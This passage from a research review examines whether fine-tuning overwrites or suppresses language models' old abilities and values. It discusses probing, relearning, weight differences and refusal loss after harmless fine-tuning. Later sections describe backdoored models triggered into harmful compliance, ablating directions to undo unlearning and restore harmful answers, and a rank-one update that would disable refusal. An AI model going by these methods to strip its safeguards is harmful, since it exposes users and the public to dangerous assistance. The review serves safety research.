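Probing gave a similar result. In most conditions, a linear probe recovered the number of a's about as well from the fine-tuned model as from the original. It did worse only at the higher of the two learning rates tested, and only when the model had seen very few questions about b's in pretraining.

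Attention maps show which earlier tokens a transformer draws information from. The compiled model drew on the a's in a string, and it still did after fine-tuning at a low learning rate. With a higher learning rate, it also began to draw on the b's, but only if the fine-tuning data contained no shortcut.

The last test, reverse fine-tuning, trains the model on the old task again and measures how quickly the ability returns. Jain and colleagues used a lower learning rate than in the original fine-tuning, to make it harder for the model to learn the task from scratch. A control model that had learned to count b's but never a's needed about 4,500 steps to count a's perfectly, and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. Models that had practised both letters in pretraining needed between 100 and 1,000 steps. Models that had rarely practised b's needed about 3,000, which is faster than the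 control but not a sudden recovery.

The ability also survived an attempt to remove it directly. Jain and colleagues trained models to give the number of b's when asked for the number of a's. Reverse fine-tuning restored the correct answers about as fast as it did after ordinary fine-tuning.

One variant of the experiment resembled the gate in the compartmentalized account. During pretraining, three signals all meant "count", but two of them appeared only in questions about a's. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to count b's, using only the third signal. Afterwards, the model could no longer count a's when given that signal, but it still counted them perfectly when given either of the other two, provided it had practised b's often enough in pretraining. McCloskey and Cohen's network had also received a signal showing which list applied, yet it lost the first list anyway. A signal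 can evidently protect an old ability, but only after the right kind of earlier training.

### High learning rates

These results come from fine-tuning at low learning rates. Jain and colleagues limited their claims to rates 10 to 1,000 times lower than the pretraining average, and when they used higher rates on the compiled models, the old computation sometimes disappeared. A compiled model fine-tuned at a rate of 0.01 recovered its ability to count a's even when the reverse fine-tuning used a rate of only 0.0001, but a model fine-tuned at 0.1 didn't recover it.

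A learning rate that leaves one model's old computation intact can damage another's, even when the new task needs that computation. Another compiled model found the fifth-largest letter in a string by sorting the letters and then reading off the fifth. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned it to find a letter at a different position in the order. A learning rate of 0.0001 left the sorting intact and changed only the reading step, and the model got 91% of the new questions right. A rate of 0.001, which had left the counting model's procedure in place, damaged the sorting, and accuracy on the new task was below 30%.

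Accuracy before fine-tuning is also a poor predictor of how much of a skill will survive. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that models trained in different ways can score the same on a skill but lose substantially different amounts of it in later fine-tuning. Introducing the skill early in pretraining helped preserve it, as did replaying old data or penalizing change in later stages. The benefits of these measures were mostly additive.

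### Stories without twists

Jain and colleagues also tried to make 91-million-parameter models stop writing plot twists. The models were trained on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which each story comes with an instruction listing features it should have, such as dialogue or a twist. Leaving stories with twists out of the fine-tuning data had a limited effect, and the models still wrote twists in 44% or 69% of stories, depending on the learning rate. A method called randomised deletion worked better. It also left out the stories with twists, but it paired some of the remaining stories with an instruction to include a twist, so the models learned to ignore that instruction.

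The researchers then trained the models on stories that all had twists. Their control had never seen a twist in pretraining. The fair comparison is between this control and the models that had gone through randomised deletion, because all of them started at 12%:

| Steps of training on twists | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised deletion, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
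| Randomised deletion, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Control, never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

After 30 steps, 56% of the first model's stories had twists, compared with 31% of the control's. This suggests that randomised deletion had left some of the ability in place. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up, so testing the models only at the end would have shown no advantage.

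The percentages look noisy, though. Nearly all of Jain and colleagues' results in this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, so each is probably based on about 16 stories. If so, the difference between 56% and 31% is nine stories against five, which could easily be chance. The classifier that detected twists was also only 92% accurate, which may be why the control seemed to write twists before it had been trained on any.

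The loss on stories with twists is a better measure because it does not depend on the classifier or on a small sample of generated stories. For the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached. Linear probes also detected twists almost as well after fine-tuning as before, especially at the lower learning rate. I would put more weight on these two results than on the proportion of twists, and together they make a reasonable case that the ability survived.

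### Losing a skill or mistaking the task

A model could also fail at an old task because it no longer recognizes when the task applies. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed this explanation in 2024 under the name of implicit inference. On this view, a language model first infers from the prompt which task it faces, and fine-tuning biases it towards the tasks in the new data. If t stands for a task, the probability of an answer y to a prompt x is

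P(y|x) = Σ P(t|x) · P(y|x,t)

where the sum runs over tasks. P(t|x) describes how the model identifies the task, and P(y|x,t) how it carries the task out. Suppose the old procedure is right 90% of the time on some kind of question and the new one 10% of the time. If the model picks the old procedure for 95% of these questions, its accuracy is 86%. If fine-tuning lowers that share to 30%, accuracy falls to 34%, although the old procedure works as well as ever.

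The probability of picking the new task corresponds to the gate g(x), and like the gate formula, this formula can fit any change in behaviour. To make it testable, researchers have to change how the model identifies the task without retraining it. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, did this with four chat models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on sequences of language tasks. They gave each model worked examples of a task and used activation patching to find the ten attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that most affected its answers. Adding up the average outputs of these heads gives a function vector, a list of numbers that signals to the rest of the model which task to perform.

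Adding the original model's function vector for HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, raised a fine-tuned model's score by 7.3 points on average. But because this vector came from the original model, it could have supplied something that fine-tuning had erased. Subtracting the function vector of the most recently trained task is a cleaner test because it adds no information about HellaSwag. In one case, this raised the HellaSwag score from 39.5 to 49.1, so the new task had evidently been interfering with an ability that was still there.

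Some scores recovered without any deliberate attempt to restore them. Llama 2 7B Chat's score on an object-counting test fell to 67% of its original level after the second task in a fine-tuning sequence, then rose to 122% two tasks later. Overwriting can't easily explain this recovery, unless the later tasks happened to teach something similar.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that new functions overshadow old ones without overwriting them, but this seems somewhat too strong. The interventions restored only part of the lost performance, and for the added vectors they reported the best result from five layers. They also fine-tuned with LoRA, which restricts how each weight matrix can change and may have limited the damage. One of their results also fits poorly with implicit inference. Worked examples should make a task easier to identify, yet after training on classification tasks, Llama 2 7B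 Chat's HellaSwag score fell from 59 to 24 with five worked examples in the prompt, and only from 58 to 47 without them. Jiang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had distorted the way the model infers a task from examples. This is possible, but it means the model had lost some of its ability to learn from a prompt, which it also had before fine-tuning.

### Facts that a model stops giving

One problem with reverse fine-tuning is that it teaches the ability it is meant to detect. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them, such as their date of birth. They then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

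To test whether the facts were still in the model's weights, they retrained it on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining could restore the model's ability to answer such questions, but it did not include the facts in the test. Accuracy on the test half was nearly 100% when the model was retrained after the first 150 steps of the new task, and still 96% when it was retrained at the end, so almost everything the model seemed to have lost was still in its weights.

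Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting, and suggest that it also explains why a model can recover its refusals from a few examples. They trace the problem mainly to the lowest layers. Keeping those layers fixed during fine-tuning raised accuracy on old tasks from 11% to 44%, while the best of the other methods they tried reached 22%. In Jain and colleagues' models, by contrast, the wrapper tended to be in the later layers, so its location is not the same in every model. The results may differ because the shortcut in Jain and colleagues' models required a correction to a finished count, while Zheng and colleagues' fine-tuning may have changed how the model processed the question.

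### Fast suppression and slow drift

Most of these experiments test whether the old ability survives one fixed amount of fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned their grammar model for up to 10 million steps, ten times as long as its pretraining, and the old representations eventually disappeared.

The model had 12.6 million parameters. In its grammar, a hidden symbol at the top of a tree expands into a pair of symbols, each of these expands into another pair, and after four levels there are 16 tokens. In the main experiment, each symbol could expand into any of six pairs, which work like synonyms. No two symbols share a pair, so every sequence has only one possible tree. For fine-tuning, the researchers removed three of each symbol's six pairs and trained the model on sequences that used the remaining three.

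This makes it possible to separate using a rule from understanding it. Suppose the pairs "pq" and "rs" both stand for the symbol K, and the fine-tuning data drops the rule for "rs". A model adapted to the new data should stop writing "rs", but it could still read "rs" as K when it appears in a prompt.

Luo and colleagues had the model generate thousands of sequences and counted how often it used deleted rules. To measure how the model represented those rules, they swapped one pair in a sequence for a deleted synonym and compared the model's activity on the two versions. A similarity near 1 means that the model represents the synonyms alike. They also trained linear probes on sequences with only the remaining rules to identify hidden symbols, then tested the probes on sequences with deleted rules. Finally, to check that the model still uses the old representations, they gave it a context full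 of deleted rules and measured how well it predicted a continuation that used the remaining ones.

The share of deleted rules in the model's output fell quickly from one half to almost zero. Rules at the bottom of the tree disappeared first and those at the top last. With k rules left per symbol, the time for deleted rules at level ℓ to disappear grew roughly as k^(ℓ/2), so with three rules left, those at the top took about five times as long as those at the bottom (3² / 3^(1/2) ≈ 5.2). The researchers attribute this to a weaker training signal at higher levels, because tokens are less strongly correlated with hidden symbols further up the tree. Their derivation strictly applies only to the lowest level, and they leave open why the formula also works for the others.

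Long after the model had stopped writing deleted rules, its representations of them were almost unchanged, and it still used them to predict what came next. Their similarity to the original ones fell only after orders of magnitude more training, and the predictions got worse at about the same time.

In between, the model is a clear case of global suppression. Luo and colleagues gave it the first half of a sequence that used many deleted rules. The model usually interpreted those rules correctly, but it still wrote the second half almost entirely with the remaining rules.

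### Why the representations last longer

Luo and colleagues attribute the difference in speed to whether weights move through consistent updates in one direction or through random noise. They train with Adam, which rescales its updates so that each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. If every step is in the same direction, the weight moves about ηt in t steps.

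If the direction of each step is random, most of the movement cancels out. The squares of the steps add up, so the average squared distance after t steps is η²t, and the typical distance is its square root, η√t. Solving both expressions for t gives the number of steps needed to reach a distance d:

steady push: t = d/η

random noise: t = (d/η)²

If d is 100 times the size of a step, a steady push needs 100 steps and noise needs 10,000. Reducing the learning rate to a tenth makes d equal to 1,000 steps' worth of movement:

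| | Steady push | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| d/η = 100 | 100 steps | 10,000 steps |
| Learning rate cut to a tenth, d/η = 1,000 | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |

The steady push takes 10 times as long as before, and the noise takes 100 times as long. In practice the two changes may require different distances, but that does not alter the effect of the learning rate.

Luo and colleagues argue that training on the new data steadily reduces the model's use of the deleted rules but, on average, neither protects nor damages its representations of them, which would therefore decay only through noise. They tested this with three learning rates covering a tenfold range. As the explanation predicts, the curves for the three rates coincided when use of the rules was plotted against tη and the representations against tη², where t is training time and η is the learning rate.

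This may explain why high learning rates did so much damage in Jain and colleagues' experiments. Raising the rate tenfold causes as much random drift as taking 100 times as many steps at the original rate. The argument doesn't apply exactly, because Jain and colleagues trained their compiled models with a different method, whose step size does depend on the size of the gradient.

Three further experiments support the explanation:

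- Luo and colleagues changed the loss so that it ignored any wrong token once its probability was below about 1/3,000 of the top token's. The use of deleted rules levelled off at a small value, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before. Continued pressure against the deleted rules therefore wasn't the cause.
- They added a pull towards the original weights. The model stopped using the deleted rules just as quickly, but the representations decayed later, and with a strong enough pull they lasted for the whole run.
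- They added weight decay, a common technique that shrinks weights towards zero. It moves the weights away from their original values over about 1/(ηλ) steps, where λ is its strength. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, for example, that is 100,000 steps. When this was shorter than the time that noise would have taken, the representations disappeared sooner.

The pull towards the original weights seems the most useful of these for a developer who wants to keep an old ability. It also means that two models fine-tuned for the same number of steps can retain very different amounts of the old model, depending on settings that hardly affect how they behave.

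### What relearning speed measures

At various points during fine-tuning, Luo and colleagues put the deleted rules back into the data and measured how long the model took to use them normally again. While the representations were intact, the model relearned the rules at the upper three levels much faster than a new model learned them. Once the representations had decayed, it still relearned the top-level rules faster than a new model did, but it relearned the rules at the other levels more slowly.

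But relearning became slower even before the probes detected any loss. Fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable, and retraining had to undo that. At the bottom level, which a new model learns almost at once, the fine-tuned model was slower than a new model from the beginning. Strong suppression can therefore slow relearning even when the representation is intact. This experiment used a single training run, but the same problem could affect any use of reverse fine-tuning. So although quick relearning compared with a control is good evidence that something survived, slow relearning is weak evidence that it didn't.

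### From grammar to natural language

Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison in a 34-million-parameter model pretrained on documents that switched at random between English and French from sentence to sentence. During English-only fine-tuning, they tracked the model's representation of French by comparing its activity on French sentences with its activity on the same sentences with their words shuffled. If the two become very similar, the model no longer distinguishes meaningful French from jumbled French words.

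This similarity began to rise quickly after about 100 steps, by which time the model had already stopped writing French. French context also stopped helping it predict English sentences. After 1,000 or more steps of fine-tuning, the model needed almost as much training to relearn French as a model trained only on English needed to learn it. An English and Turkish version gave similar results, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on how closely related the languages are.

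Events happened in the same order in the bilingual experiment as in the grammar experiment, but the interval was much shorter. A hundred steps covered about 3.3 million tokens, a thousandth of the model's pretraining. A fine-tuning dataset of a few thousand long examples could be that large, so we can't conclude from the grammar experiment that representations always outlast any realistic amount of fine-tuning. A much larger model might retain them for longer, but the bilingual experiment can't settle that.

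Luo and colleagues only partly reproduced the result in larger models. They fine-tuned the 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a model for writing code, on Python files with a single style of indentation or of inserting values into text, then checked what happened to the other styles. They report a similar separation between behaviour and representation "in limited cases". Even a clear result would have concerned formatting habits, which are very different from honesty or refusal.

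### Abilities and values

All of the experiments above mainly test abilities, such as counting, recalling a fact or interpreting a grammar rule, but a value such as honesty is also a disposition. Luo and colleagues' model kept its understanding of the deleted rules for a long time but lost its disposition to use them almost immediately. If honesty behaved the same way, a fine-tuned model would still represent the truth but stop telling it, and it would be strange to say that its honesty had survived.

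According to these experiments, fine-tuning most easily changes the connection between an intact representation and the model's output. This makes the wrapper hypothesis look less reassuring, because that connection is arguably the most important part of a value, even though it is a minor detail for a skill like counting. Still, a developer who wants to restore the value would have much less to rebuild if the representation is still there.

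The fine-tuning in the grammar experiment was also unusually mild, because the new data was a subset of the old and so didn't contradict what the deleted rules meant. Luo and colleagues also tried replacing all the rules at one level with new ones. The model first fell back on whatever patterns remained valid below that level, then slowly learned the new rules from there upwards. They measured performance on the new grammar, so their results don't show how much of the old one survived. Training a model to be dishonest or to help with crimes might be more like replacing rules than deleting them. If such training pushed steadily against the old representation, the time to lose it would scale as d/η instead of (d/η)², and the long delay might not occur.

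Finally, the artificial abilities were trained far more heavily than many values are. Every sequence in Luo and colleagues' pretraining used the grammar, and Zheng and colleagues trained their model on the biographies for 80,000 steps. Refusal gets much less training, so it may be less firmly learned.

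## What do the changes in a model's weights reveal?

Researchers rarely know exactly what an old ability consists of in a real language model, but anyone with the weights from before and after fine-tuning can subtract the old weights from the new ones. This gives a weight difference, ΔW = W_new − W_old, for each weight matrix in the model. Computing it requires no training data or test questions.

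Fine-tuning may change few weights, or change them in only a few directions. This is much weaker evidence than it seems that most of the old model, including its values, is still there. However, some uses of the weight difference do provide evidence about what survived.

### A weight difference as a gate

Most of a transformer's weights belong to matrices that multiply the model's activity x to give an output Wx. After fine-tuning, the output is W_old·x + ΔW·x, so ΔW·x is the change on that input. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits any matrix into simple pieces:

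ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far x points along a direction v, multiplies the result by a strength σ, and adds that amount to the output along another direction u. The strengths are the matrix's singular values, and the directions are its singular vectors. The v directions are all at right angles to each other, and so are the u directions. The pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest, and the matrix's rank is the number of pieces with nonzero strength.

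LoRA keeps the rank low by training two thin matrices, B and A, and using their product (times a constant) as ΔW. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, LoRA with a rank of 8 trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Suppose ΔW has a rank of one. The change in output is then

ΔW·x = σu(v·x)

If σ is 5 and a coding prompt gives v·x = 2, the output moves by 10 along u. A chat prompt with v·x = 0.02 moves it by 0.1, and an input at right angles to v doesn't move it. So v·x acts as the gate g(x), although it can exceed 1 or be negative.

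Fine-tuning could produce such a gate without anyone intending it. In plain gradient descent, each training example adds a term e·xᵀ to ΔW, where x is the activity entering the matrix on that example and e depends on the error. The v directions are therefore weighted sums of these x vectors, and an input at right angles to all of them would produce the same output from the matrix as before fine-tuning.

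However, real inputs are rarely at right angles to the training data. A coding prompt and a chat prompt are both English text in the same chat format, so they produce much of the same activity in the model. If v includes some of what they share, the gate is partly open for both. Training on code alone doesn't discourage this, because the data contains no chat examples on which the model could be wrong.

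The deeper the model, the less likely a prompt is to be unaffected. A model with 32 layers, seven adapted matrices per layer and a rank of 16 has 3,584 v directions, and a prompt is unaffected only if it activates none of them. If it activates one in an early layer, every later layer receives a different input. The nonlinear steps between the matrices can also amplify a small change or cancel it.

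The nonlinear steps can even create a gate when the added change has none. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a fixed steering vector that was added to the activations at the last token of every prompt but produced risky choices only when the prompt contained a trigger. Because the vector was the same for every prompt, the condition must have come from the original network. The vector may have made the model's existing attention respond to the trigger. The form of ΔW in one matrix is therefore not enough to determine whether there is a gate.

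### Intruder dimensions

Researchers can also decompose the whole weight matrix before and after fine-tuning, rather than decomposing ΔW, and compare the strongest singular vectors. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) did this for LLaMA2-7B and the smaller RoBERTa-base in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*. After LoRA, some of the strongest singular vectors resembled none of the original ones, meaning that their cosine similarity with every original vector was below a chosen threshold, such as 0.5. The researchers call such vectors intruder dimensions. Full fine-tuning, which lets every weight change freely, almost never produced any among the ten strongest singular vectors.

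The original singular vectors span the whole space, so any new direction is a combination of them, but it can still be unlike each one. Suppose a new direction is spread evenly over 100 of them. The squares of its cosines with those 100 vectors must add up to 1, so each cosine is √(1/100) = 0.1.

A new direction becomes the strongest in a weight matrix only if fine-tuning strengthens it enough. Suppose the original matrix stretches an input along its strongest direction by a factor of 10, and an input along the new direction by a factor of 3. Fine-tuning then adds a piece that stretches an input along the new direction by θ, with its output at right angles to the old outputs. The combined matrix stretches that input by √(3² + θ²). At θ = 5 this is 5.8, well below 10. At θ = 12 it is 12.4, so the matrix's strongest direction now comes mostly from the fine-tuning data.

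To test whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the strongest one in each matrix:

W = W_old + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Here σuvᵀ is the intruder's part of the fine-tuned matrix, and λ scales that part, with 1 leaving it unchanged and 0 deleting it. The researchers measured forgetting as the rise in pretraining loss. In a LLaMA2-7B model fine-tuned on mathematics at rank 256, setting λ to 0.3 removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on mathematics by only 0.1%. When they instead shrank original directions of similar strength, forgetting got worse.

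The loss of accuracy was larger with a rank of 16 on the same mathematics data, where the same λ removed 47% of the forgetting but also 15% of the accuracy. A milder λ of 0.7 removed 28% of the forgetting and 2.7% of the accuracy.

Some of the damage could be reversed without giving up much of the new skill, whereas subtracting all of ΔW would simply restore the old model. That part of the forgetting was interference with computations that still worked, which counts against overwriting. It also counts against a gate confined to mathematics, because a direction that responded only to mathematics would not have made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Suppression across all inputs, or a gate that also responds to much other text, fits the result better than either of the two main accounts.

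Intruder dimensions are not the only cause of forgetting, so a fine-tuned model without them may still have forgotten a great deal. Full fine-tuning produced almost none, yet it caused more forgetting than LoRA in the main comparisons. LoRA caused more forgetting when RoBERTa was trained on six tasks in a row, with each task adding its own intruder dimensions.

### When an intruder appears

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out how strong an update must be to create an intruder. From the singular values of an original weight matrix, they calculate a critical strength θ̄, assuming that the new direction has no special relationship to the old ones. The update can then grow by a factor of

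s* = θ̄ / (strongest singular value of ΔW)

before an intruder appears. If θ̄ is 6 and the strongest piece of ΔW has strength 4, s* is 1.5 and the matrix has some room left. A value below 1 means that the update has already crossed the threshold.

Xie and Alanwar trained 18 LoRA adapters (sets of LoRA weights) on seven base models, scaled each update up and down, and recorded the scale at which intruders appeared in 9,840 scans of individual matrices. The formula predicted this threshold to within a factor of two in 82% of the scans. Guessing each adapter's median threshold for all of its matrices does about as well, at 83%, although that guess requires running the scans first. The formula was better at identifying which matrices had intruders before any scaling. Given one matrix with an intruder and one without, it ranked them correctly about 89% of the time.

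Models differed widely in how close they were to the threshold. With the same training recipe and a rank of 256, intruders appeared in 91% of Mistral-7B's matrices and in none of OLMo-2-7B's. Halving the learning rate cut Mistral's share from 91% to 27% and eliminated most of the forgetting without hurting performance on the new task. Jain and colleagues had also found that low learning rates preserve old abilities, and a threshold like this may be part of the reason.

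Xie and Alanwar also tested whether the location of an update matters apart from its size. They scaled up either the matrices past their threshold or the ones below it, keeping the total change in the weights the same. In Mistral, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, where lower is better) rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they scaled the matrices past the threshold, and to only 39 when they scaled the others. I wouldn't rely much on this comparison, because 221 of Mistral's 224 matrices were past the threshold, leaving only three in the other group. In Qwen2.5-7B, where the split was more even at 143 to 53, the damage differed by a factor of about 1.6.

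A cleaner test used artificial updates of equal size. An update concentrated in one randomly placed direction created an intruder in every matrix tested. An update spread over 16 directions created intruders only at three times the strength, and one aligned with the strongest original directions created none at any strength.

This explains the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data for the same number of steps. The changes were spread over roughly 385 directions per matrix in Qwen and 345 in Llama, so the strongest new direction reached less than 1% of the critical strength. LoRA must fit its update into a few directions, and some of them become strong enough to dominate.

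How well full fine-tuning preserves the original directions is less settled. Si, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*, fully fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on common-sense questions and found that the strongest singular vectors ended up nearly at right angles to the originals, while the weaker ones hardly moved. They and Shuttleworth and colleagues measured different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Si and colleagues compared each new vector only with the original of the same rank. If two directions of similar strength swap ranks, this method gives a cosine of zero for both, although neither has changed. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared each new vector with all the original ones, so their method would not count a swap as a change and is better for testing whether an original direction still exists.

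### Sparse changes in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning appears to leave most of a model's weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models from before and after this stage and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights were the same, compared with only 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. When they repeated two of the training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time, they got nearly the same models.

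The cause seems to be the data more than the algorithm. Mukherjee and colleagues count preference training as reinforcement learning, including DPO, a method that trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers. That allowed them to compare both kinds of training on both kinds of data. The figures are shares of unchanged weights:

| | Data close to what the model would already produce | Data unlike the model's own answers |
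|---|---|---|
| **Supervised fine-tuning** | 69% to 91% | 7% |
| **DPO** | 81% | 7% to 8% |

The rows come from several different models, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but the differences between columns are much larger than those between rows. Removing the usual penalty for moving away from the original model only reduced the share of unchanged weights from 70% to 69%. These results fit Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that training on a model's own answers keeps the shift in behaviour small.

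However, some weights appear unchanged only because their changes are rounded away. These models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) explain in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that a change to a weight w is lost to rounding if it is smaller than about |w|/256. For a weight of 0.05, that threshold is about 0.0002, while a typical step in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003. At each step in their experiments, about 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient, but about 99% kept the same rounded value. Training software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights in which small steps add up, so some rounded values eventually change. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the share of unchanged weights falls as training continues.

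Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, remeasured the share of weights left unchanged, using a test suited to this format. It was 36% to 92% after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 19% after supervised fine-tuning. Most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. But rounding can't be the whole explanation, because five training runs that started from the same model, with different data and algorithms, tended to change the same weights.

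Zhu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning left the strongest singular vectors and their strengths almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning rotated the vectors considerably and altered the strengths. This difference doesn't depend on counting unchanged weights, and it appeared even between two versions of Qwen3-14B that were equally good at mathematics. Of the findings about weights alone, it is probably the best evidence that supervised fine-tuning can come closer to overwriting than reinforcement learning does.

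Even so, the method that changes the weights less may not protect a value better. The trading-ship Charter kept more of its influence after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning, though Baines and colleagues did not examine the weights.

### Does a small change leave old values intact?

A sparse update can still have high rank. Mukherjee and colleagues examined updates that changed nearly every matrix in the model and had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. A change has no effect on an input only if the input is at right angles to every v direction, and a full-rank update to a square matrix leaves no such input. A reinforcement-learning update can therefore leave 80% of the weights unchanged and still affect every prompt, if only slightly, so sparsity is not evidence for a gate.

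A low rank doesn't protect a trait either. Suppose that a model's refusals depend on a single direction r, of length 1, in the output of one matrix W. Consider the update

ΔW = −r·rᵀW

The new output is Wx − r(r·Wx), which is the old output with its component along r removed. The update has rank one. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and stretches all directions equally, the update is 1/64 (1.6%) the size of W, measured by the square root of the sum of squared weights. But it would stop the model from refusing anything in any context. The update does have a gate, since it changes the output only for inputs that used to produce a component along r, which are exactly the inputs the model would have refused.

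Conversely, a large change in the weights can leave the model's function the same. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues rotated some of the attention weights in Qwen3-4B-Base in a way that preserves its function. Subtracting the old matrices from the rotated ones would give a large, dense ΔW, which could be misread as a sign that the model had lost whatever those matrices contained.

The size, sparsity and rank of a weight difference therefore do not show whether fine-tuning overwrote the model's values or added conditional behaviour on top of them. Determining that requires running the model to see which inputs activate the changed directions and what those directions do to the output.

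### Reading new behaviour from the weights

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) combine the weight difference with the model's activity. In each layer, they decompose ΔW for the two matrices whose outputs feed directly into the model's running activity, and keep the 20 strongest u directions from each. They then run ordinary conversations through the model and record how closely its activity aligns with each direction. They flag any new prompt or answer for which this alignment falls outside the range seen so far.

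In tests on models with backdoors, which comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret trigger, the method flagged at least 93% of the answers to triggered prompts in eight of nine setups and 67% in the ninth. It flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations. The method never uses examples of the trigger, so the leading directions of ΔW evidently correspond to the new behaviour, and ordinary prompts don't activate them to the same degree. This is what the compartmentalized account predicts. However, the models' developers trained them to behave differently with and without a trigger, so the result shows that fine-tuning can add conditional behaviour but not that it usually does.

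The evidence from ordinary fine-tuning is more mixed. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three widely used assistants and had another model describe what the conversations with the most extreme values along each direction had in common. Qwen 2.5 7B had 26 directions related to emoji, Llama 3.1 8B had two and OLMo 7B had one. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

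However, some of OLMo's training left little trace. Zhong and Raghunathan found no direction for political content, though it made up roughly 2% to 4% of the fine-tuning data they sampled. Mathematics made up 5% to 8% of the data but only 1.5% of the directions. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that this training may not have changed OLMo's behaviour much, and OLMo was poor at mathematics. Alternatively, the changes may have been spread over too many directions for any one to stand out, as in Xie and Alanwar's fully fine-tuned models. A missing direction is therefore weak evidence that a trait didn't change.

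The most informative experiments removed a direction and checked whether earlier knowledge or behaviour returned. Zhong and Raghunathan did this with models that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities. Their method flagged between 36% and 95% of answers on the removed topics. When they deleted the flagged directions from the activity of Zephyr-RMU, a model trained to forget dangerous knowledge, it recovered 77% of its original performance on biology and 39% on cybersecurity. Deleting a direction adds no information about biology, so the recovered knowledge must have still been in the weights, and fine-tuning had blocked its use.

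The results for other models varied. One had learned to produce nonsense instead of harmful answers, and deleting directions and adding a short text to the prompt raised the success rate of harmful requests from 10% to 82%. But a model trained to forget Harry Potter resisted the same treatment. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that training it on altered facts about the books edited its knowledge more deeply. That would be closer to overwriting, but the model may instead have resisted because the suppression was spread over more directions than they removed.

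## Why does refusal fail after fine-tuning on harmless data?

Researchers have studied refusal more closely than any other trait, partly because models lose it so easily. A company that fine-tunes an assistant on ordinary instructions and answers may find that the assistant now helps with harmful requests it used to refuse, even though nothing in the data contradicts refusing.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly refusal fails. They made two additional versions each of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by adding safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. They then fine-tuned the originals and the new versions on 100 or 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a public dataset of everyday instructions. The table gives the harmful-answer rate (the share of harmful requests that a model answers) and the score on MMLU, a general knowledge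 test with four options per question. Each cell shows the result before fine-tuning, after 100 examples and after 5,000.

| Model | Safety examples added | Harmful-answer rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 6.2%, 75.4%, 71.2% | 68.6%, 55.0%, 28.0% |
| Llama | 256 | 0%, 85.7%, 74.8% | 66.5%, 52.5%, 30.6% |
| Llama | 10,000 | 0%, 59.6%, 67.6% | 63.1%, 47.2%, 27.6% |
| Qwen | None | 7.3%, 63.6%, 57.9% | 74.3%, 69.7%, 50.6% |
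| Qwen | 256 | 0%, 72.4%, 69.4% | 74.0%, 70.9%, 49.3% |
| Qwen | 10,000 | 0%, 67.5%, 57.6% | 73.7%, 68.7%, 48.5% |

Extra safety training brought the initial rate down to zero but gave no reliable protection afterwards. The effect also appeared with another dataset and another way of teaching refusals. After fine-tuning on 100 examples from Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions, the rates were between 64% and 80%. A Llama model that had learned to refuse through DPO went from 0% to 67% after fine-tuning on Alpaca. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on Dolly also made answers from larger Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, substantially more harmful.

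### Recognizing harm and refusing

A model could stop refusing because it no longer recognizes harmful requests, or because it recognizes them and answers anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent a request's harmfulness separately from refusal.

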